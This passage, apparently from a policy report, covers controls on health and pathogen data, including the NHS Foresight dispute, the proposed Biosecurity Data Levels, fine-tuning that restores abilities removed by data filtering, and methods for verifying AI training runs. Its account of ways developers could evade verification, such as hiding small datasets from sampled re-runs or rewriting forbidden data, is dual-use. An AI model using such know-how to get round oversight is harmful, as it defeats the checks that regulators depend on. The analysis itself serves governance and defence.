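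NHS England replied that its GP Profession Advisory Group had reviewed the project's data-sharing agreement. It also said that only approved researchers could work on the data and that staff checked every result, according to Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025). It still agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

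Much of this reply doesn't address the complaint. The doctors asked whether the permission covered the project, and keeping the data in a secure environment doesn't make a use permitted. The point about the advisory group is more relevant, but reviewing an agreement for Covid research isn't the same as approving a plan to train a generative model. NHS England's public statement doesn't make clear whether the group knew about that plan.

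Foresight was arguably Covid research. The records cover the pandemic and the years just before it, and include vaccinations. Researchers could use the model to study how the pandemic changed people's later health, and training it on complete histories would be a sensible way to do that. On this view, the team was using a new method for an already approved purpose, and nobody asks doctors to approve every new statistical method.

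But the model predicts any of 40,000 kinds of event, most of which have nothing to do with Covid. The applications on the developers' poster are forecasting demand for care, finding patients at high risk, and simulating clinical trials. NHS England also listed uses beyond Covid research among the team's future aims. The team may well have intended to ask for wider permission before starting on those uses, but by then it would already have used the Covid records to build the general model.

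A reviewer can compare a table of strokes after Covid with the permission because the table answers only one question. A generative model can be used to answer questions that nobody had thought of when the reviewer approved the project. If the permission is limited to one subject, someone has to restrict what people ask the finished model or accept that the limit no longer restricts much.

The doctors' objection therefore seems well founded, even if NHS England did follow its own procedures. NHS England could also have told doctors in advance. Pulse reports that in May 2025 it wrote to family doctors' practices about extending OpenSAFELY beyond Covid research, which gave doctors a chance to argue about that change before it happened.

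In July 2025, NHS England's page still described Foresight as paused. A year later, medConfidential said the investigation report did not appear to be public, so outsiders have little basis for judging whether the project broke the law.

### The preprint and its critics

In August 2026 the developers posted a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) describes it as containing no results from the environment. The team hadn't asked staff to check any results for release before the pause, so it had none it could publish.

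medConfidential then asks what the team based its claims of success on in May 2025, when two government ministers praised the project. In its view the researchers must either produce checked results, admit that the claims had no basis, or admit that they took information out without a check.

This account is hostile, but the question is a good one. A researcher could have watched the model perform well on her screen and told the press office that it looked promising. That would be natural and would reveal nothing about any patient, but strictly speaking it would still be an unchecked result. Output checks protect patients, but because nobody outside has seen any checked numbers here, the public also has no evidence about whether the model worked.

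medConfidential also objects on privacy grounds. It points out that de-identified records are still legally personal data, and says that projects like this one work around patients' wishes instead of respecting them. It also argues that a very large model holds patients' data in a form that no one can check. This is an exaggeration, because researchers have tests for memorisation, but those tests are weakest for large generative models like this one.

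It proposes instead that researchers test the model inside the environment and release only what they learn. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which showed that a cheap steroid, dexamethasone, helped certain Covid patients. Doctors could read that finding, question it and act on it without a copy of any data or model. This approach is attractive where a model leads to a simple rule. It wouldn't work as well for Foresight's main purpose, because a prediction that draws on a patient's whole history may not reduce to a rule a doctor could remember. The NHS would have to host the model and send back predictions instead.

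The secure environment did give NHS England one real advantage. It kept the model and the records in one place under NHS England's control, so NHS England could halt the work as soon as it agreed to, and could delete the model if the review went badly. UK Biobank closed its platform just as quickly but is still writing to hundreds of institutions about their copies of its data.

### Which control failed

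Matching each case to the control that should have prevented it makes the cases easier to compare. All of them originated in Britain and they were discovered in different ways, so they cannot be used to estimate how often each control fails.

| Case | Control that failed | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Second Xiangya and Tongji listings | Person (borrowed logins), then output (no check) | Anonymous tip and the search that followed |
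| Listing linked to Beijing and Shanghai | Output, in UK Biobank's view; who did it is unknown | The same search |
| Training company's materials | Not established | Another anonymous tip |
| Records on GitHub | Copies released earlier | Journalists and UK Biobank's own searches |
| Missing confirmations of deletion | Copies released earlier | UK Biobank's own files |
| Foresight | Purpose, though NHS England disputes it | Objections from doctors' representatives |

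No case in the table involves someone breaking through the isolation of a secure environment, so stronger isolation would have prevented none of them. The committee says that hacking played no part in the UK Biobank sales. The people involved reportedly logged in with a working account and used the download button. The older copies were on the researchers' own machines, so there was no controlled setting to break into.

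The borrowed logins mattered only because two controls failed. With a proper output check, the postgraduate could have looked at volunteers' records but would have struggled to export all 500,000. A system like OpenSAFELY, where researchers never see the real records, would have prevented even the looking. UK Biobank would find it hard to use that design for every project, since its researchers work with everything from questionnaires to brain scans, but it could use it for the simpler ones.

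Foresight needs a different remedy because it lacked a permission that mentioned AI training and set out what the finished model could be used for. Complete logs of every program and every record would have confirmed that the team trained the model on the data it said it had used, which nobody doubts. If a frontier developer trained on licensed medical records and declared them honestly, an inspector could likewise verify every file without learning whether the patients' doctors had agreed.

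The older copies are the hardest problem, because the controls in a secure environment only work on data that are still inside it. UK Biobank can vet people more carefully, narrow its permissions and check every export from now on, but those measures don't affect a file that a researcher downloaded in 2015 and forgot about.

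## Keeping dangerous biological data inside secure environments

UK Biobank can't recall the files that researchers downloaded years ago. Bloomfield and colleagues hope to avoid this problem with dangerous biological data by controlling new data from the moment it is produced. Their proposal, published in February 2026 as a short article in the journal Science and a longer paper, is the most explicit plan so far for using secure environments to limit what AI models learn.

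Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, trace the idea to a conference for the 50th anniversary of Asilomar, a 1975 meeting on the risks of recombinant DNA. More than 100 researchers at the anniversary conference endorsed controls on data that could help people use AI to develop bioweapons.

Jassi Pannu, one of the proposal's authors, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* that the controls are mainly meant to stop small groups and lone individuals. A pandemic virus is a poor weapon for a government, which would first have to vaccinate its own population secretly. Small groups and individuals can currently download most data anonymously, so Pannu thinks even minor barriers would help. If that is right, the environment doesn't have to withstand a foreign intelligence service to be useful.

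### Five levels of data

The proposal sorts pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) according to what an AI model could learn from the data. Each level also has the controls of the levels below it.

| Level | What a model could learn | Main controls added |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below | None, or optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | The general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) | Managed access, logs, limits on bulk downloads |
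| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Proof of identity, hardware login keys, hidden marks for tracing leaks |
| BDL-3 | How viruses that infect people spread, cause disease, evade immunity or resist treatment | Approval of each use, work inside a secure environment |
| BDL-4 | How variants of potential pandemic viruses become worse than the natural ones | Screening of users in advance, the strictest monitoring |

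The data levels don't correspond to laboratory biosafety levels, despite their similar names. The vast majority of biological data would be BDL-0 and stay open. An estimated 1% would be restricted, according to Cognitive Revolution.

The top levels consist mostly of functional data, which record what happens when a virus's genome changes, for example whether antibodies still recognise the virus. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that these data are especially useful for training dangerous models, because it is hard to predict from a genome alone how a virus will behave in a living body.

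Only BDL-3 and BDL-4 data would have to stay in a secure environment. Approved researchers could apparently still take away copies of BDL-1 and BDL-2 data, as researchers using UK Biobank once did. Hidden marks might show whose copy had leaked, but the authors admit that marks that survive editing are hard to make.

### Models trained without viral data

The whole scheme depends on models needing certain data to gain the matching abilities. Two developers have tested this by leaving data out.

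The developers of the protein model ESM3 removed viral proteins from the training data of the openly released version. That version became much worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins but hardly any worse for other proteins. The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model, left out viruses that infect eukaryotes. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) compared Evo 2's predictions with 16 sets of laboratory measurements on human viruses. The average correlation was 0.034, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

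Evo 2 has no counterpart trained on the complete data, so it isn't clear how much of this weakness comes from the missing viruses. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, trained the same kind of protein model with and without viral proteins, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion weights. At the largest size, leaving out the viral proteins lowered the correlation by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of measurements on viral proteins. Results for 186 sets on other proteins barely changed.

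Leaving out viral data also reduced performance on viral proteins more in larger models. Ordinary models got better at both viral and non-viral proteins as they grew. Models trained without viral data improved 99% as much on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones.

This is good evidence that leaving data out works, but it has limits. Most of the drop in performance came from a single family of viruses, and some other families showed almost none. The researchers trained each model only once. The scores also measure how well a model predicts viral proteins, not how much it could help someone cause harm.

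### Putting the ability back

Anyone who has a model's weights can fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. In *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Evo 2 on the genomes of 110 viruses that infect people. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on viruses that infect only bacteria.

They first measured how well each version predicted the next letter in 12 human-virus genomes that weren't in its training data. Random guessing among DNA's four letters would score 4, and perfect prediction would score 1. The original Evo 2 scored 3.83, the comparison copy 3.73 and the copy trained on human viruses 3.55. The difference between the two fine-tuned copies wasn't statistically significant.

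The other test was to recognise mutations that help the Covid virus escape antibodies, although that virus was not in any version's training data. The copy trained on human viruses scored 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A specialist tool scored 0.8, so fine-tuning had restored only a little of the ability.

Other results are less reassuring. Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 for about 29 chip-hours and raised its correlation on human viruses from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the level of a model trained without exclusions. Maiwald and colleagues restored almost all the performance their models had lost, using less than $80 of computing time even for the largest model.

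Filtering seems to last longer in general language models. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. But Maiwald and colleagues estimate that this much fine-tuning would cost under $100. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls filtering effective and selective but "not necessarily durable". It adds that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they could safely release their weights.

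These results weaken the case for relying on developers to leave data out and strengthen the case for controlling access to it. The $80 doesn't cover finding the missing sequences, which was no obstacle because most are public. If the data had been locked away, the attack would have been much harder. Maiwald and colleagues also found that leaving out some virus families mainly affected the model's performance on those families. They call this encouraging for controls on data, because the model didn't readily learn about one family from the others.

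Securing the data on a single species wouldn't be enough. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Evo 2 on close relatives of a virus they had held back, its predictions for that virus quickly improved. Learning carried over much less between more distantly related groups.

### Training inside the environment

Suppose a vaccine researcher wants a model that predicts which variants of a virus her vaccine would fail to stop. The data she needs are BDL-3. Bloomfield and colleagues use the Five Safes to describe how she could train it:

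- Her institution signs an agreement that limits her to work in the public interest and rules out dangerous aims. She may also need training in biosecurity.
- The environment holds only the data her project needs, preferably as summaries calculated from the sequences.
- Her code runs on isolated machines with graphics processors, no inbound internet connection and controlled installation of software. Software can score the risk of each job before it starts.
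- Staff check her results for dangerous sequences, usable laboratory instructions and advice on improving a pathogen, as well as for private information.

The environment would also have to prevent people from extracting the training data from a researcher's model. If she trained it on highly hazardous data, she couldn't export the raw weights. She might be able to export a less hazardous model after safety tests, if she accepted conditions on its use.

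Some of the measures used for health records need more thought before they are applied to data about viruses. Some environments publish a log of every job, which is safe for OpenSAFELY because its published code reveals nothing about patients. But a program that singles out particular mutations could reveal which ones matter, so it would be better to show the log only to inspectors. Summaries are also a doubtful safeguard, since a summary good enough to train a useful model may also be good enough to train a dangerous one.

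All of Us, the American health research programme, already lets researchers build models in its online workspace but does not let them take the models out, according to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025). The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, doubt that this approach suits biological data in general, because it restricts AI development so much. They accept it, however, as an example of how to contain the whole process, from the data to people's use of the finished tool.

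Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they have no examples from large-scale AI training, but this matters less for specialised biological models. Maiwald and colleagues' largest model has 3 billion weights and was trained on about 315 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token, training it would take about 4,700 chip-hours, or roughly $19,000 at the prices they assume. That is about half the computing time UKRI offered each project on a national supercomputer. A lack of computing power therefore won't stop many people from training such models, which is a good reason to focus on the data.

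General frontier models have started to learn biology in the same way. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave AI models the beginnings of little-studied bacterial proteins and asked them to predict the next amino acid. Claude Fable 5.2 did better than every openly available protein model in the comparison. Nothing in that test was dangerous, but a company that wanted to include BDL-3 data in a model like this would have to do at least that part of the training inside the environment, and might then be unable to take the weights out. It would almost certainly leave the data out. For frontier companies, the proposal therefore works mainly as a ban, and outsiders would need a way to confirm that the companies had obeyed it.

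### Dangerous results that reveal nobody

Privacy rules protect the person a record describes. Pannu points out that medicine has strong systems for this kind of individual risk and much weaker ones for risks to society, where "the globe is your patient". A result can be disclosive, meaning that it reveals something about a person, without being dangerous, and the reverse is also possible:

| Result | Disclosive? | Dangerous? |
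|---|---|---|
| Average stroke rate by age group | No | No |
| A table showing that a clinic's only patient over 90 had a stroke | Yes | No |
| A model that ranks changes to a virus by how much they help it spread | No | Yes |
| Single patients' records, linked to the features that made their virus spread faster | Yes | Yes |

Checkers who look only for disclosive results could approve the model in the third row, just as they could approve a list of dangerous mutations. The model could be unsafe to release even if it reproduced none of its training data.

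Some privacy rules are counterproductive for dangerous biological data. Combining many records protects the people in them, but combining many experiments on a virus makes the conclusion more reliable, and so more useful for misuse. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest limiting some results to aggregate measures, statistics or vetted summaries. Vetting is the important part of this proposal because an aggregate result can be the most dangerous information in the environment.

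Checkers have to test what a model can do to judge whether it is dangerous. Black and colleagues call for tests that can rule out a harm with reasonable confidence. They note that average accuracy may be a poor guide, because someone planning an attack can tolerate many failures. A model that is usually wrong but occasionally produces a working design could be more worrying than one that is consistently mediocre. Checkers would also have to consider what the model could do after $80 of fine-tuning.

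There is no agreed threshold, and Maiwald and colleagues say there are no benchmarks yet for translating scores like theirs into biological risk. Until there are, a flat ban on exporting weights trained on the most hazardous data seems sensible, even though it will sometimes keep a harmless model inside the secure environment.

### Public data and harmless data

The proposal covers only new data, but many virus sequences are already online. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* notes that if developers leave viral data out of a model's training, other people can fine-tune the model on the viral data that is still online.

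The authors reply that biological data take money and expertise to produce, while computing power and code are easy to get. Much of the functional data that would matter most for future models may not exist yet, so a rule that applies in the laboratory could still cover those data when they are produced.

This is fairly convincing for functional data and much less so for plain sequences, but most of the evidence is about sequences. The data removed from the training sets of ESM3, Evo 2 and the models built by Maiwald and colleagues were sequences, which are BDL-1 data. The experiments therefore provide the strongest evidence for the level where public copies are most common, and little evidence about the levels that would need a secure environment.

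A model might also learn dangerous skills from harmless data. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict how successful a virus will be from sequences alone. They say the framework will need revision if models can generalise well enough from such data.

In one experiment, Maiwald and colleagues took a model trained without viral proteins and fine-tuned it on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins. This closed 63% of its original gap to the ordinary model on viral proteins, compared with 82% when they included viral measurements. On a separate set of tests, the figures were 33% and 51%. Functional data about viruses seem to help, but the model regained a good part of its lost ability without them. Restricting access to the viral measurements would therefore have slowed someone down but not stopped them completely.

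More fundamentally, the National Academies argue that nobody can separate in advance the data that would teach a model to make a virus more harmful from the data that help it confirm that a virus used to carry a vaccine is safe. The main option would be to exclude large amounts of data, which they consider impractical and more likely to hinder research.

That is a strong argument against deleting the data but a weaker one against keeping them in a secure environment, where the vaccine researcher could still use them. Its strength there depends on how well the environment works. If she has to wait eight months for access, as she could under the European health data rules, she may well choose a different project.

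### Outbreaks

Scientists most need to share data quickly when a new disease appears, so Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, tests this idea against the early weeks of 2020. Scientists shared the first genome openly on 10 January, and Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to design vaccines before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. An expert panel would have had to decide whether to lift the restrictions before anyone knew how serious the outbreak was, and the decision might have been needed before the panel's first meeting.

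The exception may also be too narrow. Pannu says vaccine designers knew to target the Covid virus's spike protein because of earlier research on the first SARS virus. An exception for the virus causing the outbreak wouldn't cover restricted data on related viruses, although researchers could already have published the main findings.

Lifting restrictions is also irreversible, since nobody can withdraw the data from the web once the outbreak ends. An automatic trigger would be faster than a panel, but would release data on many viruses that never spread far. It might be better to approve vaccine and diagnostics groups in advance, so that they could start work inside the environment on the first day of an outbreak. This would not help a laboratory that nobody had thought to include.

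### Who sets the level

Each level above BDL-0 covers data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing American research rules for relying on scientists to apply the same phrase, which they consider too vague. They know their definitions are only a start, and they want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write objective rules based on the virus family, the type of data and the quantity.

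Under the plan, the lead scientist would use a simple tool to classify a project before collecting any data. A local or regional committee would then review the decision by a guaranteed deadline, and the board would handle the most worrying cases. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would cover private companies as well as researchers with government grants.

The plan is meant to prevent capture by keeping the decision away from both the scientists and the agencies that fund them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds much of the research it oversees, which the authors think makes it less objective. But they would still have the NIH write the first rules if Congress doesn't act. That version is the most likely to come first, although the authors trust it less.

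Levels could also drift upwards, because officials might fear being blamed for a disaster more than they fear complaints from some scientists about excessive restrictions. Deadlines, appeals and regular reviews of the rules should help with this. They help less when a committee sets a level too low, because the scientist has no reason to appeal and nobody else may know about the decision.

Even a good American board couldn't stop a laboratory abroad from publishing the same measurements. The authors say the scheme will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological research adopts similar rules. They expect countries to cooperate because none benefits from the spread of such abilities.

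Scientists also have career reasons to prefer openness. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), another post from the University of Virginia, says that promotion committees reward researchers for publishing code and weights, but that most wouldn't give similar credit for a controlled release. Withholding weights may also become less effective if AI agents can recreate a withheld tool from limited public information, as AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) warns.

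### Steps taken by December 2026

The clearest examples of restraint so far are voluntary. The developers of ESM3 and Evo 2, for example, chose to leave data out. In February 2026 Pannu told Axios that there was no expert-backed guidance on which data pose meaningful risks, so developers had to make their best guess.

Several other groups made related proposals in 2026. A January report from NTI|bio, a biosecurity group, sorts biological AI tools into four levels of risk and matches checks on users to each level. These checks would complement controls on data because they cover tools that already exist. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) proposes managed access to American biological data, including data on pathogens, partly to make scattered datasets easier to use together. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), a Harvard report from August,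 includes recommendations on governing biological data and a list of legislative proposals on biosecurity and AI.

Governments have also funded related work. In October the UK announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, with up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). Its purpose is to use AI to strengthen the country against biological threats, not to restrict training data.

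US policy also favours wider use. The White House's Genesis Mission, announced in late 2025, aims to train AI on massive scientific datasets. *Treat Biological Data as a Strategic Resource*, from a US commission on biotechnology, stresses the importance of biological data for AI. A secure environment could in principle give approved scientists better data than they have now while keeping the most dangerous data from everyone else. But someone would have to pay for it, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect small laboratories couldn't comply unless Congress funded a shared environment.

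## Showing an outsider what a training run did

A ban on training frontier models on the most dangerous virus data would be hard to enforce if the only evidence were the developer's own logs. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence that a developer would struggle to fake even when it controls the machines. Most of them are considering agreements between rival states, so they assume that a cheating developer would have a government's backing. A national regulator could accept weaker evidence from a domestic company because it can also question staff and fine the company.

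Most of the methods use hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, changing one letter gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct a large file from its hash or find a second file that matches. A developer can give a verifier the hash of a training file and keep the file itself secret, which cryptographers call committing to the file. If the verifier asks to check the file later, the developer can't substitute another one. The hash doesn't show that the file is harmless or that the developer trained on it.

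### Accounting for the chip-hours

In compute accounting, a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did and the verifier checks the entries. The data centre then tries to show that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

A data centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the developer can account for 68.4 million of them, some spent on training a declared model and the rest on serving customers. That leaves 3.6 million, or 5%. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a plausible working speed for an Nvidia H100, the missing hours could have held

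3.6 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The unexplained 5% is about half that amount, so two months of unexplained computing would be about enough to train a model that reaches this threshold.

The missing hours may have an innocent explanation, because chips sit idle between jobs and sometimes break. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates failure rates using Meta's training run for Llama 3, which had 419 interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips. Baker and colleagues suggest telling idle chips from busy ones by comparing the data centre's measured electricity use with what the declared work should have needed.

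This comparison would have to be very precise. Lucid Computing, which develops verification technology, aims to estimate computing from power use with an error of at most 10% (*Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*). A consistent 10% error at the data centre above would hide about 10²⁵ operations a month, which is the EU's whole threshold. The developer could also overstate the computing a job needs, declaring 50 million chip-hours when an efficient program would finish it in 40 million. To detect this, the verifier would need to know how fast the job ought to run, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

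Accounting, like counting chips, gives no information about the data, and no realistic set of accounts would be precise enough to detect undeclared training of small models. Maiwald and colleagues' largest protein model took 4,700 chip-hours, which would be one part in 15,000 of the month's total, and Wei and colleagues' fine-tuning of Evo 2 took only 29 chip-hours.

The accounts also cover only chips that the verifier knows about. According to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, satellites reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s. At the speed assumed above, 10,000 chips would reach the EU threshold in a month. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it had located the buildings that house only 15% of the total. (It used public sources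 and looked only for large sites, so inspectors with legal powers would do better.)

New chips are easier to track because few factories make them. Nvidia has begun to require cloud companies outside the United States to run software that verifies where its chips are, as Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. This helps with the search for hidden data centres, but verifying a chip's location doesn't show what data it is being used to train on.

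### Repeating samples of the run

To learn about the data, a verifier can repeat parts of the training and see whether they come out as the developer declared. The idea is known as proof-of-learning. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that inspectors use a version of it to enforce rules on large training runs, by comparing records from sampled chips with the developer's account of the run. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking deep-learning research, gives a clear recent version:

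1. The developer divides the run into short segments. For each one it saves the weights at the start, a list of the training examples used, and the weights at the end.
2. It combines the hashes of many segments into a single hash and publishes that. It can later prove that any particular segment was among them.
3. A random draw picks the segments to check. The random numbers come from a source that doesn't exist until after step 2, so the developer can't know in advance which segments to keep honest.
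4. The verifier loads the starting weights of each chosen segment, trains on the listed examples, and measures how far the result is from the weights that the developer recorded.

If a developer secretly added virus measurements to a segment, the declared examples wouldn't produce the resulting weights. The developer could instead record the weights that the declared examples do produce, but then the record wouldn't lead to the model it built. The verifier also has to check that each segment starts where the previous one ended, and that the released model matches the last entry in the record.

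Saving everything would take an enormous amount of storage, since one copy of a frontier model's weights can fill a terabyte or more. *SciCheck* reduces the storage needed by making the draw at the end of each pass through the data, so the developer can then delete the segments that weren't chosen.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, also in 2023, addressed two further ways to cheat. A developer might start from a model it had already trained in secret, so they required it to commit beforehand to the random numbers used to generate the starting weights. The developer might also list training examples it never used. A model does unusually well for a while on examples it has just seen, so they checked the saved weights for this improvement on the listed examples. If it is missing, the list is probably false. This check resembles the membership tests that checkers use on medical models, but it is easier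 because the verifier has weights from just before and just after the relevant training.

Repeating a segment honestly won't give exactly the same weights, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the result. For example, a computer that keeps seven digits gets 0 if it adds 1 to 100 million and then subtracts 100 million, but gets 1 if it subtracts 100 million from 100 million and then adds 1. Thousands of chips working together may add numbers in a different order each time. Software can force a fixed order, but *OVIG* (2026) warns that this can slow training or change how it works. *OVIG* instead compares the corrections that training makes to the weights, and accepts differences up to a limit set by experiment.

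The limit on how much a re-run may differ from the original matters a lot for small datasets. A verifier that accepts only tiny differences will accuse honest developers, but one that accepts larger differences could mistake the effect of a few dozen hidden examples for rounding error. Baker and colleagues also want tests for data and code deliberately written to fool a re-run, and list this as unsolved.

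### Why a short run is hard to catch

Repeating a whole frontier run would cost as much as the original, so the verifier would check only a sample. If the verifier re-runs a fraction f of the segments and the developer has falsified m of them, the chance of missing every falsified segment is about (1 − f)ᵐ. The table's figures apply only if re-running a falsified segment always exposes it.

| Falsified segments | Chance of missing all of them when re-running 1% | Share to re-run for a 95% chance of catching one |
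|---|---|---|
| 300 | 5% | 1% |
| 30 | 74% | 10% |
| 3 | 97% | 63% |
| 1 | 99% | 95% |

Sampling is therefore good at catching a developer that lies about much of its training, but poor at catching one that slips in a small hazardous dataset. For example, a run on 15 trillion tokens could be split into 10,000 segments of 1.5 billion tokens each. The fine-tuning that Maiwald and colleagues priced at under $100 used 300 million tokens, which would fill only a fifth of one segment.

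Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is more optimistic about sampling. A state that has signed an agreement wants any cheating to stay undetected, so even a modest chance of exposure may deter it if the penalty is large. The verifier also needs to catch it only once. This argument is persuasive for cheating that goes on for months, but much less so for a developer that needs the virus data only once and would face a 1% risk of being caught.

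The verifier can improve its chances by checking some parts of training more thoroughly than others. It could repeat every short, separately declared fine-tuning job in full, because a job that took 29 chip-hours takes only about 29 to repeat. It could also check more segments near the end of a long run, when a small dataset is more likely to leave a lasting effect. A developer could still hide the data in the middle of the run, although the model might then forget them.

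### Proving that data were absent

A developer can prove that it trained a model on a certain licensed collection of textbooks by committing to the files and having the verifier repeat a few segments that used them. If the results match, the verifier has little need to check the rest of the run. To prove that it didn't use the virus measurements, the developer has to account for every segment, because the measurements could have been in any of them.

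The verifier first has to search all the declared data. Fifteen trillion tokens is perhaps 60 terabytes of text, which a machine could read in about 17 hours at one gigabyte a second. Because the search is this quick, it makes sense to search all the data but repeat only some of the training. The search shows whether the declared data contain the measurements, and the re-runs test whether the developer used the declared data.

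But the search finds only what the verifier can recognise. Comparing hashes would catch an exact copy of the forbidden file and miss a copy with one extra space. A program that looks for similar passages could miss the measurements if the developer had rewritten them as exam questions, or had used another model trained on them to generate new training text. The verifier also needs the forbidden data, or at least a good description of it, so an inspector may have to hold the same material that the rule is meant to restrict.

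Training may also have happened before or outside the declared run. Imported weights cause the same problem here as in a hospital's secure environment, and the developer could have trained a second, undeclared model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of what such mechanisms could achieve, relies on compute accounting to show that an operation did not take place, but says that this still requires research and development. If the declared jobs used all the chip-hours, no time was left for anything else. But undeclared training can take far fewer chip-hours than any likely error in the accounts, as the protein models show.

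The developer could more realistically try to show a narrower claim, that one particular model came from one declared run that started from agreed random weights and used only files the verifier has searched. Hidden training elsewhere wouldn't affect that claim unless its results got into the declared run. The claim would be enough for a rule about which models a company may release, but not for a treaty that bans all states from training on the data at all.

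### Re-running without exposing secrets

Anyone who repeats a segment of the training run needs the developer's weights, code and data, and could steal them. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides trust, but admit that this would be difficult to arrange.

Cankaya proposes placing three small clusters, with no outside connection, inside the developer's data centre. The developer trusts one, the verifier trusts another, and a third party supplies the last. All three receive the same inputs and run the same check, and nothing leaves unless their results match. The machine that repeats the training isn't given the developer's claimed result, so it can't copy it. If there are no problems, the verifier learns little more than which records passed.

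This is a secure processing environment with an unusually strict airlock. The verifier's programs run on the developer's data inside the facility, and only a very short result leaves. Cankaya thinks even a few leaked bits could be harmful here, so the strictness matters. The whole facility might fill only three server racks, so guards could watch it much more closely than a full data centre.

A check can fail even when the developer has kept to the agreement, because a stray particle can flip a bit in memory and the checking software can have a bug. If the verifier treats every mismatch as a violation, the agreement won't last long, but a developer who cheats will blame the hardware if every excuse is accepted. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch, with the developer disclosing more at each stage.

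A zero-knowledge proof could in principle avoid all this. It shows mathematically that a computation was correct without revealing the inputs, so nobody would need to repeat the training. *OVIG* reports that such proofs still require too much computation and are too hard to use for routine training of large models. Cankaya keeps them as a backup plan in case they improve.

### Signed statements from chips

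The verifier could also ask the chips for a signed statement about their software, which is called attestation. It works through a chain of checks:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret key inside each chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. When the machine starts, the chip hashes the first piece of software before running it. Each piece then hashes the next.
3. The verifier sends a new random number. The chip signs a statement that contains this number and the hashes, so nobody can pass off an old statement as a new one.
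4. The verifier checks the signature, then compares the hashes with those of software that it has already inspected.

Attestation usually comes with confidential computing, in which the hardware shields data from the machine's owner during processing. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *GDPR Compliance with Confidential Computing in the AI Era* (2025) recommends confidential computing for training on personal data.

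The statement in step 3 identifies only the software. To cover the data, the approved training program has to hash each file as it reads it and include the hashes in a signed record. The verifier then knows that this program read these files and produced these weights. Someone still has to inspect the files, and the record won't include chips that took no part in the declared run.

With this kind of evidence, the verifier could check every segment instead of 1% of them, without repeating the training. That would expose a short run hidden inside a long one, as long as the chips' evidence is accurate. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) combines the two approaches for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model. The customer repeats chosen blocks of the work inside protected hardware and compares the results with the company's records. The blocks don't depend on each other, so many machines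 can check them at once.

Protecting a training run can slow it down, though the Consortium, an industry group, says that encryption built into the hardware keeps the slowdown small. Training is a hard test of this claim because the chips exchange results at every step and the hardware has to protect each exchange. A measurement from one chip running a trained model would be a poor guide to a training run on 10,000 chips. A regulator should want figures from a real training cluster before it makes attestation compulsory.

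Security researchers have repeatedly broken hardware protections of this kind, especially when they had physical access to the machine. The verifier also has to trust the manufacturer, which could in theory keep a copy of the keys or build in a mechanism for signing false statements. An American regulator might accept Nvidia's word about a cluster in Texas, but Cankaya doubts that rival governments would trust a commercial supplier to resist foreign governments, let alone its own.

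Inspecting the chip doesn't solve this, because someone at the factory can sabotage it by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, which adds no parts and is almost invisible even under an electron microscope. Researchers in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. This record is discouraging for AI processors, which have billions of transistors.

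### Recording what enters and leaves

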